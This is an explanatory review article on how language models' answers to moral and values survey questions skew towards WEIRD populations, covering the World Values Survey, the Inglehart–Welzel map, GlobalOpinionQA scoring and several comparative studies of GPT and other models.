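# The WEIRD Skew in Language Models' Moral Judgments, and the Cultural Benchmarks Built in Response

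## WEIRD populations, value surveys and how language models are trained

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely answer moral questions, such as whether to cut off a difficult parent, whether a white lie is acceptable, or whether abortion is justifiable. Since 2022, researchers have compared these answers with those of people in dozens of countries. Most of these comparisons have found the models closer to people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies than to people elsewhere, and researchers have built tests and datasets in response. The term WEIRD comes from psychology, and the main measures used for comparison come from survey research decades older than the models.

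### Where the term WEIRD comes from

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the acronym WEIRD in *The weirdest people in the world?*, which criticized their own field for drawing conclusions about people in general from whoever was at hand, usually students. An earlier survey of the leading journals in six branches of psychology, covering 2003 to 2007, had found that 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

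Henrich and colleagues' more contentious claim was that responses differ across populations and that the people usually studied are not near the middle of the human range. If either part were false, a narrow sample would do little damage. In the comparative studies they could find, Westerners were often at one end of the distribution, with Americans further out than other Westerners and educated Americans further out still.

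In moral psychology, WEIRD populations differ from others in what they treat as a moral matter. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues distinguished three ethics. Under an ethic of autonomy, an act is wrong if it harms someone, treats them unjustly or violates their rights. Under an ethic of community, it is wrong if it neglects the duties of a person's role, such as daughter or subordinate. Under an ethic of divinity, it is wrong if it degrades the person who does it, even if nobody else suffers, so choices about food, sex and hygiene can be moral matters. Henrich and colleagues concluded that secular, well-off Westerners rely on the ethic of autonomy unusually heavily compared with other populations. Moral reasoning also varies within countries. College-educated Americans reasoned almost exclusively in terms of autonomy, while Americans without a college education also appealed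 to community and divinity.

In *Which Humans?*, a later study comparing GPT's survey answers with those of people in 65 nations, Atari, Xue and colleagues list the differences. People in WEIRD societies tend to be more individualistic and more trusting of strangers, and less deferential to authority, less conformist and less loyal to their local group. The evidence for individualism is fairly direct. When asked to complete sentences beginning "I am", Australians and Swedes mostly name traits and attitudes, while Malaysians and Maasai more often name roles and relationships.

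Researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. Some of the most striking contrasts came from economic games in which players can pay to punish each other. In about half of the populations in one large comparison, many players punished people who had contributed more than they had, which students in Zurich or the United States hardly ever did. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, replied that players in different places may have understood the situation differently without differing deeply in their psychology. The same doubt applies to a chatbot's answers. Researchers disagree far less about the narrowness of the samples, although Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs, in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, see little progress in broadening them.

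The 2010 review by Henrich and colleagues deliberately left out personal values because people already expected those to differ between societies. They wanted to test things that psychologists took for universal, such as visual illusions. Studies of language models apply the WEIRD label mostly to values, which survey researchers study using national samples instead of student volunteers.

### The World Values Survey and its moral questions

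The World Values Survey (WVS) is a repeated survey of beliefs and values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981, and it has since reached more than 120 societies. Its seventh wave (2017 to 2022) was designed to sample residents aged 18 and over, whatever their citizenship. It required the equivalent of at least 1,200 randomly chosen people in most countries and 1,500 in very large or diverse ones. In most countries interviewers asked the questions face to face, and each national team had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. People who cannot read and have never been online can therefore take part, whereas hardly any of the text that language models learn from comes from them.

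The questions cover religion, family, politics and trust, among other subjects. In the moral questions, respondents rate actions such as homosexuality, abortion, divorce, cheating on taxes and taking a bribe from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) counts answers from 8 to 10 as "justifiable". By that measure, 81% of Swedes, 44% of Americans and 2% of Nigerians considered homosexuality justifiable. For abortion, the figures were 74%, 24% and 2%.

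The United States, the usual stand-in for WEIRD societies, is therefore far from the liberal extreme on these two items. A model that answered like the average Swede would differ greatly from the average American, and "Western" would describe it only loosely. South Korea is educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, yet only 3% of its respondents called either homosexuality or abortion justifiable. Attitudes within a country also change over time. In Britain, the share who regarded homosexuality as justifiable rose from 12% in 1981 to 66% in 2022, so any comparison of a model with "British values" depends on the year of the survey.

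### From ten answers to a point on a map

Many studies of models use the Integrated Values Survey (IVS), which merges the WVS with the European Values Study, a sister project with many of the same questions. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used 393,536 responses from 112 countries and territories, gathered between 2005 and 2022.

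To make so much material comparable at a glance, Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel chose ten items. Respondents report:

- how happy they are and whether they trust other people;
- whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, and whether they have signed a petition;
- how important God is in their lives and how proud they are of their nationality;
- how justifiable they find homosexuality and abortion;
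- which political goals they put first, and which qualities they want children to learn (two short indices).

Tao and colleagues set out the arithmetic that turns these answers into two numbers. They first standardize every answer: they subtract the average for that question and divide by the standard deviation, which puts a four-point question and a ten-point question on the same footing. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten standardized answers,

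PC1 = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀,

that varies most from person to person. It next finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with PC1, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. A rotation of the two axes makes each question count mainly towards one of them. Two fixed formulas (1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01) put the scores on the map's usual scale, and the average over a country's respondents gives the country its position.

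The result is the Inglehart–Welzel map. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in public life. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. Researchers can place a language model on the same map by asking it the ten questions and applying the same weights to its answers. They can then use the straight-line distance between the model's point and a country's point to measure how much their answers differ.

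Reducing ten numbers to two axes loses a good deal of information. The axes account for 39% of the variation between individual respondents, although in Inglehart and Welzel's analyses they account for more than 70% of the variation between country averages. Two populations can also land on the same spot with quite different sets of answers. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the drift of richer and better-educated populations towards the secular, self-expressive corner as an "emancipatory moral progression", but the map's users need not share that interpretation, since nothing in the calculation makes one corner better than another.

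Cultural distance is a different number, and the two are easy to confuse. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology*, devised a scale on which any population can serve as the starting point, and most users start from the United States. The method borrows the fixation index, a measure of how far apart two populations are genetically, and applies it to WVS answers. In its standard form the index is

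F = (H_T − H_S) / H_T,

where H_S is the chance that two people from the same country give different answers to a question, and H_T is the same chance for two people drawn from both countries pooled together. Suppose 60% of one country and 40% of another, equally large, answer yes. Then H_S is 0.48, H_T is 0.50 and the distance is 0.04. With 90% against 10%, the distance rises to 0.64.

Measured distances between countries are small on this scale. In *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, a study of students on an American MBA programme, the students' home countries were between 0.025 and 0.192 from the United States. Even at 0.192, over four fifths of the variation in answers is within countries, so a phrase such as "Nigerian values" is shorthand for a distribution of answers.

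### How a language model is trained, and by whom

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and different people's text and judgment enter at each.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in passages from a very large corpus. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make the one that came next more probable. Nobody labels opinions as good or bad at this stage, so the moral content comes from the people who wrote the corpus and the engineers who chose and filtered it. Atari and colleagues point out that people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, to use the internet, or to have writing that AI companies can easily obtain. Language narrows the pool of writers further. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective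 Global Opinions in Language Models*, studied a model from the AI company Anthropic whose pretraining text was mostly English. Still, a corpus contains many voices, and a pretrained model can continue either a sermon or a forum quarrel in the style of the original.

Supervised fine-tuning narrows those voices to one. The developer collects example requests and answers, and the model learns to predict each answer from its request, in much the same way as it was trained before. The answers reflect the judgment of the people who write them, often contractors or company staff, and of the people who wrote the guidelines they follow. If the guidelines recommend a balanced reply to a question about abortion, the examples will teach the model those people's idea of balance. Developers also use answers generated by another model, whose habits can pass to the new one.

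In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. Two newer methods, DPO and KTO, don't use a separate reward model. DPO learns directly from pairs, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. In all three methods, it matters who the raters are, because the usual set-up has one score for everybody. If 70% of raters prefer A, the score favours A, and training pushes the model towards A for the other 30% as well.

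Written principles can replace some of the human raters. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model criticizes and compares answers using a "constitution", a list of principles chosen by the company. Durmus and colleagues studied a model trained with both human feedback and such principles. Most of the feedback on helpfulness came from North Americans, whose demographics roughly matched the US census. The principles for honesty and harmlessness drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States. They add that nobody could predict the combined effect. For many other models, the training sources themselves are unknown. Tao and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed little about its training data after GPT-3.

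### Four things that go by the name of cultural alignment

Strictly, cultural alignment means that the values a model expresses match those of some population. Researchers also use the term for three other properties, and a model can have any one of the four without the others. Table manners can illustrate the differences. In much of India, people eat with the right hand and keep the left away from food because they associate it with washing after using the toilet.

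| Property | A test with the left hand | What the answer has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed values | "How wrong is it to eat with the left hand?", with no country in the prompt | A population's answers to the same question |
| Cultural adaptability | "At a family dinner in India, a guest eats rice with his left hand. Is that acceptable?" | The local norm |
| Cultural knowledge | "Which hand do people in India customarily eat with?" | The fact |
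| Preferences between answers | A visitor asks for advice on Indian table manners; which of two replies is better? | The choice of raters from a given place |

NormAd, a benchmark of short stories set in named countries, tries to detect models that know a cultural rule but don't adapt their judgments to it. A model might answer the factual question correctly and still find nothing wrong with the guest in the dinner story, because the story never mentions the rule and the guest has harmed nobody.

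A second model might classify the guest's behaviour as wrong when asked to apply Indian standards, but as a matter of etiquette when the prompt names no country. Such a model can describe Indian norms but doesn't apply them by default. That is good enough for a travel assistant, but less clearly so for a chatbot advising an Indian teenager on a family quarrel, since the teenager may want to know what is right rather than what other people think.

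A model can also match a country's values without knowing its customs. None of the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map concerns food, so a model could match India's position on the map exactly and still be wrong about which hand to eat with. Raters' preferences are separate from both values and knowledge of customs. Raters in Chennai might favour a reply that states the rule plainly, while raters in Chicago might favour one that adds a reassuring word for left-handed guests. Both replies are factually correct, but a model that learned only from the Chicago ratings would tend to give the second one in Chennai as well.

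## GlobalOpinionQA: comparing a model's answers with each country's

GlobalOpinionQA is a collection of survey questions and the answers people in each country gave. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published it in June 2023, along with a method for scoring how closely a language model's answers resemble each country's. The method scores only the opinions a model expresses.

### How the score works

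The dataset holds 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the WVS. One asks whether men make better business executives than women, and another asks whether employers should put citizens before immigrants when jobs are scarce. Durmus and colleagues had a language model sort the questions by topic, and most went into "politics and policy" or "regions and countries". Moral questions are a minority, so a country's overall score depends more on questions such as whether the economic problems of Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's own country.

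The comparison has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a question with lettered options, followed by the opening words of a reply that breaks off just before the letter. They record the probability the model assigns to each letter.
2. For each country where the survey asked the question, they take the share of respondents who chose each option.
3. They measure the distance between the two sets of percentages, subtract it from 1, and average the result over the questions.

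The first step requires the model to choose among the survey's answer options. When the model could write freely about sex between unmarried adults, it picked "depends on the situation" and added that, as an AI system, it doesn't make moral judgments. Such disclaimers don't affect the score.

In symbols, the similarity of model m to country c over n questions is

S(m, c) = (1/n) Σ_q [1 − D(P_m(q), P_c(q))],

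where P_m(q) and P_c(q) are the model's and the country's percentages on question q, and D is the Jensen–Shannon distance. *CultureBank* (2024), a later project that reuses the dataset, writes the distance out as

D(P, Q) = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)].

M is the average of the two distributions, taken option by option. KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all options of pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ). It grows as P moves away from M. With base-2 logarithms, D runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have no option in common.

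### A worked example: democracy or a strong economy

One question asks which matters more, a good democracy or a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Among respondents, 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone else chose democracy. For the United States, the model's distribution is then P = (0.0135, 0.9865), the country's is Q = (0.412, 0.588), and the midpoint is M = (0.21275, 0.78725). The two divergences are

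KL(P‖M) = 0.0135 log₂(0.0135/0.21275) + 0.9865 log₂(0.9865/0.78725) = −0.054 + 0.321 = 0.267

KL(Q‖M) = 0.412 log₂(0.412/0.21275) + 0.588 log₂(0.588/0.78725) = 0.393 − 0.248 = 0.145.

Their average is 0.206, and its square root is 0.454, so the similarity is 1 − 0.454, or about 0.55. For Russia, the midpoint is (0.42215, 0.57785) and the divergences are 0.694 and 0.512, so the distance is 0.776 and the similarity is about 0.22. The similarity for Turkey, where opinion was almost evenly split, is 0.49.

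These numbers depend on conventions that differ between papers. Durmus and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithms. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 would multiply every distance by about 0.83, which raises all the scores but keeps the countries in the same order. Leaving out the square root is a bigger change because it gives large disagreements relatively more weight, which can change the order when scores are averaged over many questions. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) omits the root but credits its formula to Durmus and colleagues, who included it.

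| Scoring rule, same answers | United States | Turkey | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − distance, base-2 logarithms | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 1 − distance, natural logarithms | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 1 − divergence (no square root), base-2 logarithms | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

A similarity of 0.6 in one paper can therefore be better or worse than 0.6 in another. Papers also differ in which questions they keep and how they extract the model's answer. For this reason, *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) warns against comparing its GlobalOpinionQA figures with those from other evaluations.

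### Default questions, named countries and translations

In the first of three experiments, Durmus and colleagues asked the model the survey questions in their original wording. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers took this as a sign of bias towards WEIRD populations, though the South American countries don't fit that label well. They published the result as a shaded world map without margins of error, so it supports a broad regional pattern better than an exact ranking. Shuffling the answer options left the main conclusions largely the same, and the amount of RLHF did not strongly affect which countries the model resembled.

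The second experiment used cultural prompting, which the team calls cross-national prompting. For each of six countries, they put the question "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" before every survey item. The maps show that when the prompt named China or Russia, the model's answers became most similar to that country's.

The results on individual questions look less impressive. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model by default put 0.8% on "morally unacceptable" and 67.3% on "depends on the situation". When asked to answer as a Russian, it put 73.9% on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% on "morally acceptable". Among actual Russians, about 31% chose "unacceptable" and 42.1% chose "acceptable". The prompt therefore moved the model's figure for "unacceptable" from about 30 percentage points too low to about 43 too high. Its explanation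 cited conservative views on sexuality, traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. But about 31% of Americans also chose "unacceptable", so there was no difference between the two countries on that answer to explain.

For Turkey, the prompt moved one answer away from the views of Turkish respondents. The question was whether most people are better off in a free market economy, even though some are rich and some are poor. By default the model mostly agreed, as did a majority of Turkish respondents. When asked to answer as a Turk, it mostly disagreed, and its explanation attributed this to surveys and opinions of Turkish citizens. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen too little text about particular countries to learn more than superficial associations. A prompt can still bring a model's answers closer to a country's on average over hundreds of questions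 while making some answers worse.

In the third experiment, the team changed the language of the questions instead of naming a country. The model itself translated them into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Its answers did not become more like those of people who speak these languages. Even in Russian, they were closer to the answers of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians. Poor translation is unlikely to explain this, because raters who spoke the languages checked 100 translated questions and gave average marks between 4.62 and 4.88 out of 5.

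The two kinds of prompt can produce different answers to the same question. One question about free speech asks whether people should be able to call for violent protests in public or whether the government should be able to prevent it. Among Turkish respondents, 57% chose prevention. The model also chose prevention when asked in English how a Turk would answer, but it chose free speech when asked in Turkish. It had evidently learned something about Turkish opinion in training, but asking in Turkish wasn't enough to make it give the majority's answer.

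### Confident models and divided countries

Suppose a model gave each option 50% on the question of democracy versus the economy. By the same arithmetic as before, its similarity would be 0.92 to the United States and 0.70 to Russia. The real model favored the same option as most Americans but scored only 0.55, because it put almost all its probability on that option while Americans were divided. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF tend to spread their probability less evenly over the options than pretrained models do, so preference tuning makes this kind of mismatch more likely.

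A low score can therefore mean that a model disagrees with a population, or only that it puts nearly all its probability on one answer. If majorities in two countries share such a model's answer, the more unanimous country will score higher, whatever its culture. It is also unclear whether a chatbot should reproduce a population's split. Someone who asks for an opinion gets one answer, and no single answer can match a country that divides 59 to 41. Durmus and colleagues set out to measure over- and under-representation, and they make no definitive claim about the ideal level of representation.

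The score reflects how divided a country's respondents are, but not which groups disagree. According to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023), the dataset gives only the percentage of each country's respondents who chose each option. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model whose answers resemble Turkey's resembles younger Turks, religious Turks or graduates in Istanbul. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that combining a country's respondents hides much of the variation among them, but defend it as a necessary simplification.

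Comparing countries is also difficult because Pew doesn't ask every question everywhere. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a processed version of the dataset with 2,088 questions, 131 countries and 28,763 country-question pairs, or about 14 countries per question. Two countries' scores can therefore rest on largely different questions, some of which are harder to match than others. A fairer ranking would use only the questions that both countries answered, but that would leave far fewer of them.

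The Jensen–Shannon distance also ignores the order of the options. If every respondent chose "agree strongly", a model certain of "agree" would get the same score of zero as one certain of "disagree strongly". Both of the sample questions that Durmus and colleagues print have options running from strong agreement to strong disagreement, although *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), an early reuse of the dataset, kept the measure on the grounds that the options generally have no order. In practice this flaw may matter less than the others, since Wu and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their comparison of methods with a measure that accounts for order. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of public opinion in Asia, reports both a measure that accounts for order and one that ignores it.

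The most basic doubt is about construct validity, or whether a test measures what its users think it measures. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that these surveys weren't designed for language models and have limited validity for this purpose, and they urge caution in interpreting the results. A person who tells an interviewer that divorce is never justifiable probably votes or treats divorced relatives accordingly, at least to some extent. The probability a model assigns to answer B may not be similarly linked to the advice it gives about a marriage.

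The Decoder reports that a later Anthropic study looked instead at values in more than 300,000 anonymized conversations and found systematic differences between models and between languages. This approach is closer to what users see, but one problem is that Anthropic used one of its own Claude models to label the values.

### Later studies and newer models

Durmus and colleagues tested a single model from 2023. The closest follow-up is *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), which used 144 WVS questions, 66 countries and eight models, including newer ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers asked each model to write down a percentage for every option, because a model's own probabilities are poorly calibrated and can't be obtained from every model. This avoids the problem of a model putting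 too much probability on one letter, but it may also change what the test measures, since a model that writes "31%" could be estimating what people think instead of expressing a view.

Their score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for the order of the options. GPT-5 had the highest average across all countries, 0.86. The geographical pattern was similar to the earlier one. R1 scored 0.90 with the United States and 0.89 with Chile, but 0.79 with both Egypt and Myanmar. Its answers weren't especially close to China's, which suggests that a company's location is a poor guide to whose opinions its model will express.

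Liu and colleagues also added a baseline that GlobalOpinionQA lacks, a worldwide average of the human answers, and measured how close it was to each country's answers. The average was closer to Chile than R1 was, so Chile's high score partly reflects how ordinary its answers are, since almost any moderate set of answers would be close to them. R1 was about as close to the United States as the average was, and closer than the average to some developed countries. It was further than the average from most countries, with Myanmar, Egypt and Libya among the clearest cases. This comparison is better evidence of a skew than raw similarity because it accounts for some countries being easier to resemble than others.

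Their result on language differs from the earlier one. Asking in the language of the survey improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score without any other steering rose from 0.81 to 0.84 when the questions were in Chinese. The two studies made partly different comparisons. Durmus and colleagues stressed which country's opinion a model was closer to, and a model can move towards Chinese opinion while remaining closer to American opinion. But they also reported no movement towards the opinions of people who speak the languages they tested, which conflicts with the newer finding. The models, the translations and the method of extracting answers all changed between the studies, so it's hard to say which made the difference.

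Other researchers have used GlobalOpinionQA mainly to test ways of imitating national opinion. Wu and colleagues, at Amazon, tried four open models, among them Qwen3-14B from 2025. When the prompt named only the country, the models' average Jensen–Shannon distance from the survey answers ranged from 0.32 to 0.42. A newer model isn't necessarily closer, since Qwen3-14B was at 0.41 and the older, smaller Mistral-7B was at 0.32.

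Their own method divides each country's population into groups by age, gender and other traits such as education or religion, generates several viewpoints for each group, and averages their answers. For Qwen3-14B, the distance fell to 0.28. Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting the groups by their estimated share of the population. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for the larger groups, which helps to explain this. But averaging many viewpoints also spreads probability over more options, and the coin-tossing model above shows how much that alone can raise a score. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with representing the groups correctly. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* reports a result consistent with this. On 560 Pew questions, averaging the answers of several simulated people came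 closer to the surveys than the paper's more elaborate method.

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, answer 60 of the questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries. The average estimate for an answer option was off by about 20 percentage points. All six models shared 58% of the variation in these errors, and about two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country. So if the models overstated support for an option in Kenya, they often overstated it in Germany and the United States too.

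More than a third of the variation in error was therefore not specific to any country. Zerhoudi removed some of it by measuring the average error on each question in seven of the countries and subtracting it from the estimates for the other five, which cut the error in those five from 19 points to 13. The rest of the error that the models shared varied from country to country and made up about a fifth of the total variation. A cultural skew would show up in this part, and because the models share it, their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

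Comparisons between countries were somewhat more accurate, since errors common to both cancel out, but they were still poor. Zerhoudi tested whether the models' estimate of the gap between two countries was within ten percentage points of the real gap. The data were inconclusive in about half of the cases, partly because of sampling error, which he had to approximate because the surveys don't report how many people answered each question. In the conclusive cases, the models' estimates were off by more than ten points about 64% of the time.

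## Where models fall among the world's countries

GlobalOpinionQA gives a model a separate score for each country. Other researchers have treated a model as one more country in a values survey and looked for the countries whose answers are most similar. Their work is a main source of the claim that language models are WEIRD. It leaves open whether the models' answers resemble those of Westerners or differ from everyone's and are merely closest to those of Westerners.

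### GPT as a sixty-sixth nation

In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT the questions from the seventh wave of the WVS. They collected 1,000 answers to each question, about as many as a national sample would give. After cleaning the data, they had 262 variables for comparing GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations.

They first ran a cluster analysis, which groups populations by how similar their answers are across all the variables. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away. The pattern was similar when they looked separately at six sets of questions, such as those on trust or economic values. GPT was especially close to WEIRD populations on questions about political attitudes.

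The study's best-known number comes from an analysis in two steps:

1. For each nation, the researchers paired GPT's average answer on every variable with that nation's average answer, and calculated the correlation across all the pairs. This gave each nation one number for its similarity to GPT.
2. They then correlated those similarities with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, using the scale that Muthukrishna and colleagues devised. Distances were available for 49 nations.

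The second correlation was r = −.70, so GPT's answers tended to match a nation's less well the further that nation was culturally from the United States. Cultural distance statistically accounts for about half of the variation between nations in their similarity to GPT (r² = 0.49). Using only the nations' rank order gave a correlation of −.72. The relationship also held in a model that allowed for geography, a necessary check because neighbouring countries tend to have similar values and so aren't independent evidence.

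Wealth and development predicted a country's similarity to GPT even better. The correlation was .85 with the UN's Human Development Index, .85 with the logarithm of GDP per person and .69 with the share of people who use the internet. Atari and colleagues treat these figures as confirmation of the WEIRD skew, since WEIRD countries are rich and have high internet use. The figures could also mean that similarity to GPT has more to do with a country's wealth and development than with whether it is Western.

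In *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), Qi, Papyshev and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Instruct with 64 countries and territories on 47 WVS questions about social values, and scored each country separately for how Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic it was. Countries that scored higher on any of the five properties tended to match the model more closely. Because the five are correlated, the researchers used a single regression to estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant. Only income and being Western remained significant. Income had the larger effect, with a standardized coefficient of −0.47 against −0.32 (negative because the outcome is distance from the model), and the effect of being Western only just reached significance.

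When Qi and colleagues told the model which country to answer for, it represented the major East Asian countries and Russia about as well as a group that included the English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America. The countries it represented badly were poorer and less educated. Psychologists often use East Asians as their non-WEIRD comparison group, and a study of language models that did the same would miss the people the models represent worst. But the result comes from one old model, which Qi and colleagues chose because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more questions and gave probabilities too extreme to compare with human percentages.

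### What the correlation leaves open

A correlation of −.70 does not mean that GPT is close to Americans. If four countries sat on a line, with the United States at 0 and the others at 1, 2 and 3, a model at 0 would be 0, 1, 2 and 3 units away from them. A model at −5 would be 5, 6, 7 and 8 units away, far from all of them. For both models, distance from a country rises exactly in step with that country's distance from the United States, so the correlation is perfect.

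The cluster analysis has a related weakness, since every point has a nearest neighbour, however far away that neighbour is.

*Which Humans?* includes another check that gets less attention than the correlation but bears more directly on where GPT falls among countries. Atari and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, the method behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, on the full set of variables. GPT was again near the WEIRD nations on the first two components, which together accounted for 34.3% of the variation, but it was an outlier from all the human populations on the third and fourth. Those two components capture more variation than any later ones, so the difference isn't limited to a minor part of the survey.

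The team concluded that GPT is an outlier among human populations and that its closest neighbours are WEIRD. A two-dimensional map tends to hide the first finding, because a model that stands apart along a third dimension can still appear in the middle of a cluster. *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026), an article based on an interview with Atari, describes the model as landing "squarely within the Western group", which is how it looks on the study's published map.

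### Shampoo, hair and beards

Atari and colleagues also tested whether GPT classifies things the way WEIRD people do. In the triad task, a participant sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two that belong together. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while hair and shampoo are related because shampoo is used on hair. Earlier research had found that WEIRD people tend to pair by category, which psychologists call analytic thinking, and that people elsewhere more often pair by relationship, which psychologists call holistic thinking.

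The team gave GPT twenty triads, ran the task 1,100 times and compared the results with data from 31 human populations. GPT's answers were closest to those of the Dutch, Finns, Swedes and Irish. The human data came from visitors to a research website, except for the Mapuche, an indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, who were interviewed in person. Volunteers with internet access may well think more analytically than others in their countries, so this comparison is weaker evidence about whole nations than the survey is.

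The self-concept task instead measured how GPT describes the average person. The team asked it to list ten ways "an average person" might complete the "I am" sentences from earlier studies of individualism. GPT mostly offered personal characteristics, as WEIRD respondents do. Some of the coding is debatable, since the paper counts "I am a football player" as a personal characteristic, although it could equally describe membership of a team. GPT's list was probably wrong about the average person, because most people are not WEIRD. But a model could make that mistake whatever answers it gives to moral questions.

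Atari and colleagues released *Which Humans?* in 2023. Henrich, its senior author, still listed it only as a preprint on his Harvard page in August 2026. Atari told MacAndrew that the team had since repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results had hardly changed, but the article gives no figures. The MFQ-2, a standard survey of moral concerns, provides some support. GPT models also answer it more like people in Western countries than people elsewhere, according to a summary in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025).

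### Five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, Tao and colleagues used far fewer questions but more models and countries. They put the ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024), and placed the answers among those of 107 countries and territories. They excluded five of the 112 in the IVS because data were missing for at least one item.

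Each question came with an instruction such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". The researchers varied the wording in ten ways, such as replacing "average human being" with "typical person" or "world citizen", and averaged the results. They tested GPT-3 with only the original wording because OpenAI withdrew the model before they began testing the others.

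All five models lay closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from the group that the map labels African-Islamic. Tao and colleagues report these distances, in units of the map:

| Model | Among the nearest | Among the furthest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) | Jordan (5.14), Libya (5.04) |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97) | Jordan (4.19), Moldova (4.17) |
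| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28) | Jordan (4.34), Libya (4.22) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) | Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) |

The models consistently favoured self-expression values such as tolerance and environmental protection. They differed more on the axis from traditional to secular values, with no trend over time. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were on the secular side, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average. Tao and colleagues discuss changes in OpenAI's training methods as a possible cause but call this speculation.

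Most of these models seem to resemble Westerners on the map. GPT-4o, for example, was only 0.20 from Finland. GPT-4 is an exception, an outlier with no country within 0.86 of it. It combined strong self-expression values with an average position on religion and authority, and few countries' averages show that combination.

But a two-dimensional map was unlikely to reveal an outlier like the one Atari and colleagues found, and ten questions leave out most of the WVS. Because the model was told to answer as "an average human being", its answers might also be an estimate of the world average instead of its own view. Finland would be a very poor estimate of that average, so there is a skew on either interpretation, but it is a skew in the model's own values only if the answers are its own view.

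### Answering as a Jordanian, answering as a Finn

Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting. For each of the 107 countries, they repeated the ten questions with an instruction to answer as an average person born and living there, and measured the distance between the answers and the country's real position.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries with a closer match |
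|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The last column alone is a poor guide to how well the technique works. Naming the country helped GPT-3 in four out of five countries, but reduced its average distance by only 12%. It helped GPT-4o in fewer countries, but reduced the average distance by 35%. GPT-4o's remaining average distance of 1.57 was still large, roughly the distance on the map between its default position and Uruguay.

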